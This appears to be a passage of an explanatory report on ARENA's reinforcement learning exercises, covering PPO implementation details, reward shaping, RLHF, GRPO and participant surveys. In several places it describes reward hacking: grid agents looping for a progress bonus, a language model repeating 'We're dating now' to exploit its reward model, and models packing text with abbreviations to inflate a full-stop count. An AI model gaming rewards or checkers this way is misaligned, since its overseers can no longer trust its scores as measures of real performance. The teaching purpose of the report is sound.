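How much it matters to distinguish time-outs from true endings depends on the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) changed OpenAI's PPO code to use the last state's value after a time-out. The changed version significantly outperformed the standard one on tasks with no natural time limit. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports the largest gains on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes reach the limit more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most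 consequential implementation detail. That seems inconsistent with CartPole, where OpenAI's uncorrected code comes very close to the maximum score.

When the deadline is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the observation and count no value after it runs out. Their Hopper agent then learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline to gain a little distance.

### Reward shaping

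CartPole gives a reward of +1 per step whether the pole is upright or about to fall. Reward shaping changes the reward so that it carries more information. For example, the reward per step could be 1 − |angle|/12, with the angle in degrees, so an upright pole would give 1 and a pole at 9 degrees would give 0.25. The agent then gets graded feedback long before the pole falls, but it is solving a slightly different problem. It might get more reward by letting the cart drift toward the edge of the track if that keeps the pole straighter.

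Some changes to the reward leave the problem unchanged. For example, Gymnasium has an alternative CartPole reward of 0 per step and −1 when the pole falls. Under either version, the discounted return rises with each extra step of balancing, so both favour the same policies.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are always safe. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let s′ be the state that follows. The safe additions have the form

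F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted shaping rewards sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the final state has potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s_0) whatever the agent did, so this kind of shaping cannot change which policy is best. Without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward guarantees this.

If a bonus rewards progress but doesn't penalize going back, a program can collect it repeatedly. Suppose it moves from a state with potential −0.5 to one with −0.4 and then returns. This bonus gives it 0.1 for every round trip. With the formula above and γ = 0.99, the two steps instead give 0.104 and −0.095, which nearly cancel.

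In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested both kinds with PPO on small grid mazes. In 20 runs with a progress bonus, no agent learned the task. They calculate that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever gives a return of about 2.0, while the goal itself gives at most 1.

The safe form does not always help either. On a map with a line of lava, a potential that measured the shortest path around obstacles sped up learning. One that measured straight-line distance made no clear difference to learning speed and led to more than twice as many deaths in lava early in training. The potentials were negative and the final state's potential had to be zero, so halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned an immediate bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step forward. A CartPole potential of −|angle|/12 would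 have the same defect, because the step on which the pole tips over would earn a bonus of almost 1.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, whose test tasks include CartPole, say that the potential Φ must also be zero when a time limit ends the episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged there. The right choice depends on how the program handles time-outs. Φ must be zero if the program treats a time-out as an ending, but should be kept if the program adds the critic's value for the last state, because a critic that learned from shaped rewards already has Φ subtracted from its predictions.

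### Breakout

Breakout needs a different network and a lot of image processing, but PPO's update stays the same. The ICLR Blog Track post lists nine implementation details for Atari.

An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in colour, or about 100,000 numbers. The program keeps only the brightness and shrinks the image to 84 × 84, which leaves 7,056 numbers. It also divides the pixel values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. Huang's team found that without this scaling, the first update produced an extremely large KL divergence.

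A single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the network receives the last four. They are four frames apart, because the program picks an action only once every four frames, repeats it in between and adds up the rewards. The four images therefore cover about 16 frames of play. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so skipping frames lets the program play roughly four times as many games in the same time. Some Atari objects appear only in every other frame, so each image takes the brighter value of every pixel over the last two frames to keep them visible.

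Two of the details alter the task during training. Reward clipping replaces every reward by its sign, so a brick worth 7 points counts the same as a brick worth 1. This lets one learning rate work across many games, but it hides the difference between large and small rewards. The program also marks the loss of a life as the end of an episode, although the game goes on. The next state's value is then treated as zero, so the agent loses all the future reward that the critic had predicted when it misses the ball. This is deliberate, whereas treating a time-out the same way in CartPole is a mistake. It may still be unwise, since Huang's team cite one paper that found it could hurt performance and another that advised against it.

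The code also presses the fire button after each reset, because Breakout does not launch the ball until the player presses it. Nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI seems to know where this piece of code came from.

The actor and critic share one convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image to pick out local patterns:

| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| Input: four stacked images | 4 × 84 × 84 |
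| 32 filters of 8 × 8, moving 4 pixels at a time | 32 × 20 × 20 |
| 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving 2 at a time | 64 × 9 × 9 |
| 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving 1 at a time | 64 × 7 × 7 |
| Fully connected layer | 512 |
| Policy output and value output | one number per action, and one value |

The network has about 1.7 million weights, 95% of them in the fully connected layer. Sharing these weights between the actor and the critic saves a lot of computation, but the policy loss and the value loss then both change them and can interfere with each other.

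In OpenAI's settings, each environment runs for 128 steps per rollout. OpenAI's code uses one environment per processor. Huang's team call this strange and use 8 environments, as the 2017 paper does. Each rollout therefore has 1,024 samples, the same as in the paper, but four passes over it instead of three raise the number of gradient steps from 12 to 16. A run of 10 million steps has about 9,766 rollouts and 156,250 gradient steps. CleanRL lists about 220 minutes for its Atari program, or 80 with a faster simulator, so a learner who finds a bug at this stage loses hours.

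### MuJoCo

Actions in MuJoCo are continuous because a robot needs a torque for each joint. The actor therefore outputs a mean μ for each joint instead of a probability for each action, and the program draws the torque from a normal distribution around that mean. Each joint also has a learned standard deviation σ that does not depend on the state. It is stored as a logarithm that starts at 0, so σ starts at 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that letting σ vary with the state made very little difference.

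PPO needs one probability ratio per action, however many joints the robot has. The official code treats the joints as independent and multiplies their probability densities, which means adding their logarithms:

log π(a|s) = Σ_i [ −(a_i − μ_i)²/(2σ_i²) − log σ_i − ½ log 2π ]

Take two joints with means 0.2 and −0.1, σ = 1, and sampled torques 0.7 and −0.6. Each contributes about −1.044, for a total of −2.088. If an update moves the first mean to 0.3, the total rises to about −2.043 and the ratio is e^0.045 ≈ 1.046. (The ICLR Blog Track post describes this as a normal distribution with full covariance, but independence means that the covariance is diagonal.)

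Small changes in the probability density of each torque compound across joints. MuJoCo's Humanoid has 17 torques, so if the density of each rose by 2%, the probability ratio would be 1.02^17 ≈ 1.40, well above the clipping limit of 1.2. A program that clips each joint's ratio separately, instead of summing the log-probabilities first, would clip nothing here.

The motors only accept torques from −1 to 1, but samples from a normal distribution can take any value. With a mean of 0 and σ = 1, about 32% of the samples for a joint fall outside that range. The program clips the torque it sends to the simulator but stores the original sample in the rollout, because it has to recompute that sample's probability later. Andrychowicz and colleagues got better results by squashing the samples into range with a tanh function. Huang's team kept the clipping to match OpenAI's code.

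Joint angles and velocities have very different scales, so the program keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each entry of the observation. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and clips the result to between −10 and 10. (The ICLR Blog Track post says that it divides by the variance, but the code uses the variance's square root.) Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalization helped a lot but clipping did not. The trained agent needs the running statistics as well as the weights, and the robot will fall over if only the weights are reloaded.

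For rewards, the program keeps a running discounted sum and divides each reward by that sum's standard deviation, without subtracting a mean. In CartPole, subtracting the mean reward of 1 would make every reward 0, so the agent would have nothing to learn from. The official code also limits the scaled rewards to between −10 and 10, though Huang's team know of no clear evidence that this helps.

The settings below come from OpenAI's code, apart from the 8 Atari environments, and are not ARENA's own.

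| Setting | Atari | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Environments × steps | 8 × 128 | 1 × 2,048 |
| Samples per rollout | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Minibatches | 4 of 256 | 32 of 64 |
| Passes over the data | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient steps per rollout | 16 | 320 |
| Clipping parameter ε | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | 0 |
| Initial learning rate | 2.5e-4 | 3e-4 |
| Actor and critic | shared network | separate networks |

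The MuJoCo settings take ten times as many gradient steps per step of experience as the Breakout settings. One million steps of experience in MuJoCo give 156,250 gradient steps, the same number as ten million in Breakout.

MuJoCo scores are a less reliable check than Breakout scores. On HalfCheetah, CleanRL's program averaged 2,262.50 ± 1,196.81, while OpenAI's averaged 1,428.55 ± 62.40. Scores can vary so much that a learner with only one run can't tell whether a low score comes from a subtle bug or an unlucky seed.

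### How ARENA writes its exercises

ARENA's exercise sets often begin as replications. The writer reproduces the main results in a notebook, starting from existing code where possible, and explains anything that was confusing. The writer then splits the notebook into exercises that each test one idea, and adds hints for the places where they got stuck during the replication. Each section should end with a result worth looking at, such as a plot, not just a passed test.

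The worked examples of this method are three exercise sets on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, so it is unclear how closely the PPO set followed it. The order of Section 3 would fit the method, because the probes test one part of the program at a time before the section moves on to balancing the pole in CartPole.

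## From PPO to RLHF: the course and its results up to 2026

ARENA's next exercise set, 2.4, applies PPO to a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from human preferences. Most of the training loop from set 2.3 still works there, because generating text, like balancing a pole, involves choosing a series of actions, each based on the current state.

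### Text generation as a control task

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one. arena-in-12-weeks maps the control task onto this process roughly as follows:

| | CartPole | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | four numbers | the prompt and the text so far |
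| Action | push left or right | the next token, out of about 50,000 for GPT-2 |
| Next state | comes from the physics simulator | the same text with the new token at the end |
| Episode | one attempt at balancing | one completion |
| Reward | 1 at every step | one score for the finished text |

Rollouts and clipped updates work as before, but RLHF programs normally set the discount factor γ to 1. According to Lambert, this is because the reward applies to the completion as a whole.

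The score comes from a reward model, a network that learns from people's rankings of different answers. In CartPole the critic can be a small separate network, but a second language model would take much more memory and compute. The companion course therefore uses a value head, which consists of two layers that read the language model's final internal representation at each position and output one number. For the smallest GPT-2, this adds about 2.4 million weights to a model of 124 million. Lambert describes a setup that needs more memory and compute, in which the critic is a full copy of the model.

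It is easy to make an off-by-one error when indexing the value head's output. A model's output at one position gives the probabilities for the token at the next position, so an action's value is at the position before it. If a prompt has two tokens and the model adds three, the actions are tokens 3, 4 and 5, but their probabilities and values come from positions 2, 3 and 4.

### The KL penalty

A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and PPO will exploit its mistakes. RLHF therefore keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and makes the policy pay for moving away from it. The KL penalty is a coefficient β times

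D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_x π_θ(x|s) log( π_θ(x|s) / π_ref(x|s) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token x.

Clipping can't limit the model's total drift, because it compares the model only with the version that generated the current rollout. A token whose probability rose by 20% per rollout would be about twice as likely after four rollouts. The KL penalty measures the total drift because it compares the model with a reference model that stays the same throughout training.

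There are two common places to put the KL penalty. Set 2.4 subtracts it from the objective, according to arena-in-12-weeks. The older method subtracts β log(π_old/π_ref) from each sampled token's reward, where π_old is the policy that generated the text. The average of this logarithm over tokens sampled from π_old equals the KL divergence.

The example below uses the older method, and all its numbers are invented. The prompt is "The film was", the completion is "great fun.", the reward model's score is 1, and β is 0.1.

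| Token | Probability when sampled | Reference probability | KL cost | Reward | Critic's value | Advantage (GAE, λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.069 | −0.069 | 0.5 | 0.418 |
| fun | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.407 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.018 | 1.018 | 0.8 | 0.218 |

The policy incurs a penalty for "great" because it is twice as likely as the reference model to write the word. It gets a small bonus for the full stop, which it has become less likely to write. The final score outweighs both adjustments, so all three tokens have positive advantages.

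Suppose the update raises the probability of "great" to 0.50. The probability ratio is now 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, which is above the clipping limit of 1.2, so clipping stops this rollout from pushing the probability higher. In the next rollout the ratio starts at 1 again, but the KL penalty for "great" has risen from 0.069 to 0.092.

Set 2.4 replaces the GAE calculation from CartPole with a simpler one. According to the companion, a token's advantage is the critic's value for the next position minus its value for the current one, with the score replacing the next value at the last token. In the example, the advantages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. This method passes credit back to earlier tokens slowly. If the critic began by predicting 0 everywhere, only the full stop would get credit at first, and "great" would get none until the critic had learned to predict the score.

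### OpenAI's RLHF code

In 2019, OpenAI published its first RLHF paper, with code, on training language models to continue passages in a particular style, such as a descriptive one, and to write summaries. In 2022, it trained InstructGPT in three stages: training the model on example answers written by people, training a reward model on people's rankings, and optimising the model against that reward model with PPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits InstructGPT with popularising PPO for this purpose.

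Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) went through OpenAI's 2019 code in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a successor to the 37-details post. Their version's learning curves on the style tasks were nearly identical to OpenAI's. Some of the details they list have no counterpart in CartPole.

One is the sampling temperature, a number that divides the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. OpenAI's code applies the same division when it recomputes log probabilities during training. Suppose two tokens have raw outputs of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of about 0.81 at a temperature of 0.7 and about 0.73 at a temperature of 1. A program that sampled at 0.7 and recomputed at 1 would start with a ratio of 0.91 for that token, although the policy had not changed. In an informal test without this division, the team saw the KL divergence rise faster than expected and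 performance get worse.

Another detail concerns where a text ends. The 2019 code always generated 24 tokens on the style tasks, even if the model produced its end-of-text marker earlier. It then cut the text at the first full stop from token 16 onward. A text with no full stop in that range got a fixed score of −1, regardless of the reward model's score. Reaching CartPole's time limit should not count as a failure, but here the programmers chose to penalise texts that reached the token limit without such a full stop, because they wanted complete sentences.

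The code also adjusts β during training. It starts at 0.15 and rises when the measured KL divergence is above a target of 6, or falls when it is below. The 2017 PPO paper tested a similar adaptive penalty, but against the previous policy instead of a frozen reference. (The worked example in the 2024 post adds β times the log ratio to the reward. It should subtract it, since adding it would pay the model to drift.)

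Adam's epsilon matters more here than in the large study of simulated robots, where it made no difference. PyTorch and TensorFlow apply it at different points in the calculation, and with the usual settings PyTorch's effective epsilon is about 32 times smaller at the first step. Weights with tiny gradients then take much larger steps, which the team found made early updates too large.

They did not try to fully reproduce the summarisation results. A run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31.21 an hour, for a total of about $3,000, and training was brittle. In one sample, the model responded to a long post about family relationships by repeating "We're dating now". The reward model scored this response 2.09, and the KL penalty subtracted only 0.59. A KL penalty limits this kind of exploitation only if its coefficient β is large enough to offset the flaw in the reward model.

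### Set 2.4: counting full stops

In set 2.4, learners build an `RLHFTrainer` class and first test it with a reward that counts the full stops in each completion. This fixed scoring function replaces the reward model, so this stage involves no human preferences. Debugging is easier because anyone can check the score by eye.

The reward is also easy to exploit. The companion course warns that without a KL penalty, the model turns to abbreviations such as "U.S.", version numbers such as "Python 2.7.12" and short, choppy sentences. With the penalty, it can raise its score and still write readable text. The course suggests an optional comparison of runs with and without the penalty, using the same starting model, prompts, random seed and settings. It also tells learners to read the generated text alongside the reward curve, which is useful because the curve alone would look like success in both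 runs.

The set continues with a more complex, sentiment-based reward, then LoRA, then GRPO. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Learners on the companion course stop before these three topics.

ARENA 8.0, the May–June 2026 run, also added material by David Quarel on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR a program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem, so there is no reward model to exploit. The checker can still have gaps, as the full-stop counter shows. Lambert reports that many RLVR training programs turn off the KL penalty.

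### GRPO and the case against the critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, even those in a pointless sentence within a correct solution. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

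Dividing by the standard deviation raises the same concern as advantage normalization in PPO. The division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out.

| Part of the PPO program | GRPO | REINFORCE-style methods |
|---|---|---|
| Critic and value loss | dropped | dropped |
| GAE | dropped | dropped |
| Probability ratio and clipping | kept | usually dropped |
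| Policy gradient weighted by an advantage | kept | kept |

REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient method from 1992, and its modern variants often subtract an average reward. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) describes GRPO's clipping as the same design as PPO's, so a learner who has written the clipped objective in set 2.3 has already implemented that part of GRPO.

It is less certain whether language models need clipping. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems and tested GRPO with different components removed. Removing the ratio and clipping changed the average score on five English mathematics tests from 25.6 to 26.5 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 37.3 to 38.3 for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and from 20.1 to 20.2 for a third. Also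 removing the group comparison, and training on raw rewards, cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 30.9, below the 32.8 it had before training.

A likely reason is that language-model training reuses its data much less. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch are common, compared with 320 in PPO's 2017 MuJoCo settings. Clipping never affects the first step. The study did not include PPO and tested only small models, so it provides evidence about one part of GRPO but does not rank algorithms.

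### PPO against its successors

DeepSeek's comparison favours GRPO, mainly because it needs fewer computing resources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that with λ at 0.95, the usual default, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ at 1 it came close. The length of the answers could explain the difference. At λ = 0.95, an error in predicting the final reward has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage estimate for a token 100 places earlier, so the estimates for early tokens depend on the critic's intermediate predictions. At λ = 1, the final reward counts in full for every token.

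*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's model, lists two other groups that had success with PPO at λ = 1. Open-Reasoner-Zero found plain PPO stable and robust with both λ and γ at 1. Logic-RL found that PPO with the same settings clearly beat GRPO and REINFORCE++, a newer variant of REINFORCE, with GRPO the weakest of the three. In contrast, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found training unstable at λ = 1 and stable at λ below 1. But it used only four problems for the unstable case and eight for the stable one, so its results are weak evidence about normal training.

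In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared all three kinds of method on a model that answers questions using a search engine. They kept the prompt, reward and other training settings the same, and measured accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| | REINFORCE | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.437 | 0.433 | 0.422 |
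| Accuracy, 3-billion-parameter model | 0.328 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Searches per question, 7-billion model | 1.35 | 1.44 | 1.97 |

PPO came last on both models and searched the most. GRPO was the least stable, and its training often collapsed. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's extra searches to a biased critic, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately. The differences in accuracy on the larger model are small. Changing only the wording of the prompt raised PPO's accuracy from 0.403 to 0.422, which is more than the gap between PPO and REINFORCE.

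The rankings do not carry over to other tasks. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) found that GRPO did far better than REINFORCE++ on three sets of multi-step tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter GRPO model beating a 7-billion one trained with REINFORCE++. Logic-RL had found REINFORCE++ better than GRPO. These results make it hard to conclude that any of the algorithms is best for language models in general.

The case for the critic is much stronger in control tasks. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with GRPO and several other methods without a critic on five control tasks, using CleanRL's default settings, a million steps and ten seeds each. PPO did substantially better on four of the tasks, including HalfCheetah and Humanoid. On HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, none of the methods without a critic learned anything without discounting.

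The exception was CartPole, where the methods without a critic often beat PPO. PPO frequently reached the maximum score of 500 and then got worse, but the team had not tuned it for the task, so the results may understate how well it can do. Even so, CartPole seems poorly suited to teaching why PPO has a critic. Learners who skip MuJoCo, as those on the companion course do, miss the tasks where the critic matters most.

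De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that language models can be trained without a critic because they start from a strong pretrained policy and get a single reward at a clear endpoint. Language models can also easily generate many answers to the same prompt, whereas each group in the control experiments mixed episodes with different starting states.

PPO is still reasonable groundwork for set 2.4. GRPO is easiest to understand as PPO with a group average in place of the critic, and someone who has implemented both can see what is lost by dropping the critic. The case for learning PPO first is weaker for someone who only wants to do RLVR. They could start with REINFORCE and a group-average baseline, add the ratio and clipping when reusing data, and leave GAE, the value loss and most of the Atari and MuJoCo details for later.

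### What participants reported

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of 10 at the start and end of each run. The table combines its reports on the ARENA 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0 runs.

| | 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025) | 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Building a PPO agent | not listed | 5.5 to 9.0 | 2.9 to 7.6 |
| Building a DQN agent | 4.2 to 7.6 | 6.1 to 9.3 | 3.3 to 7.9 |
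| RLHF, given a ready-made PPO | not listed | not listed | 4.6 to 8.5 |
| Reinforcement learning overall | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Estimated time to learn the week's content alone | 3.3 weeks | 3.0 weeks | 3.3 weeks |

Participants' confidence rose substantially in ARENA 8.0, by 4.7 points for building a PPO agent but only 3.0 for reinforcement learning as a whole. The difference would make sense if participants learned to build particular programs and also discovered how much else there was to know.

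These are self-ratings, and there was no control group. They also cover the whole taught week, including lectures, teaching assistants and pair programming, so they can't show how much set 2.3 contributed. A participant who rates themselves 8 might still write a PPO program with a faulty time limit. Scores from the participants' Breakout runs would be more direct evidence, although they would also depend on how much help each person had.

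The two most recent runs are hard to compare. ARENA 8.0 participants finished with lower scores than those in 7.0 despite the new material, but they also started lower, and ARENA notes that some people in the earlier group already knew reinforcement learning well. Most 8.0 participants thought their first self-rating had been broadly accurate, but a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves. If they were right, the true gain was smaller than the table shows.

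Participants' estimate of 3.3 weeks to self-study material taught in one week was the highest for any week of ARENA 8.0. The estimate is a guess, since they had not tried self-study, but it fits their complaints about pace. About ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, most often for being rushed, particularly in the reinforcement learning week. A similar number praised the lectures, and eight chose reinforcement learning as their favourite part of the course. Participants suggested longer lectures with less time for pair programming, or reading the material beforehand and using the session for questions.
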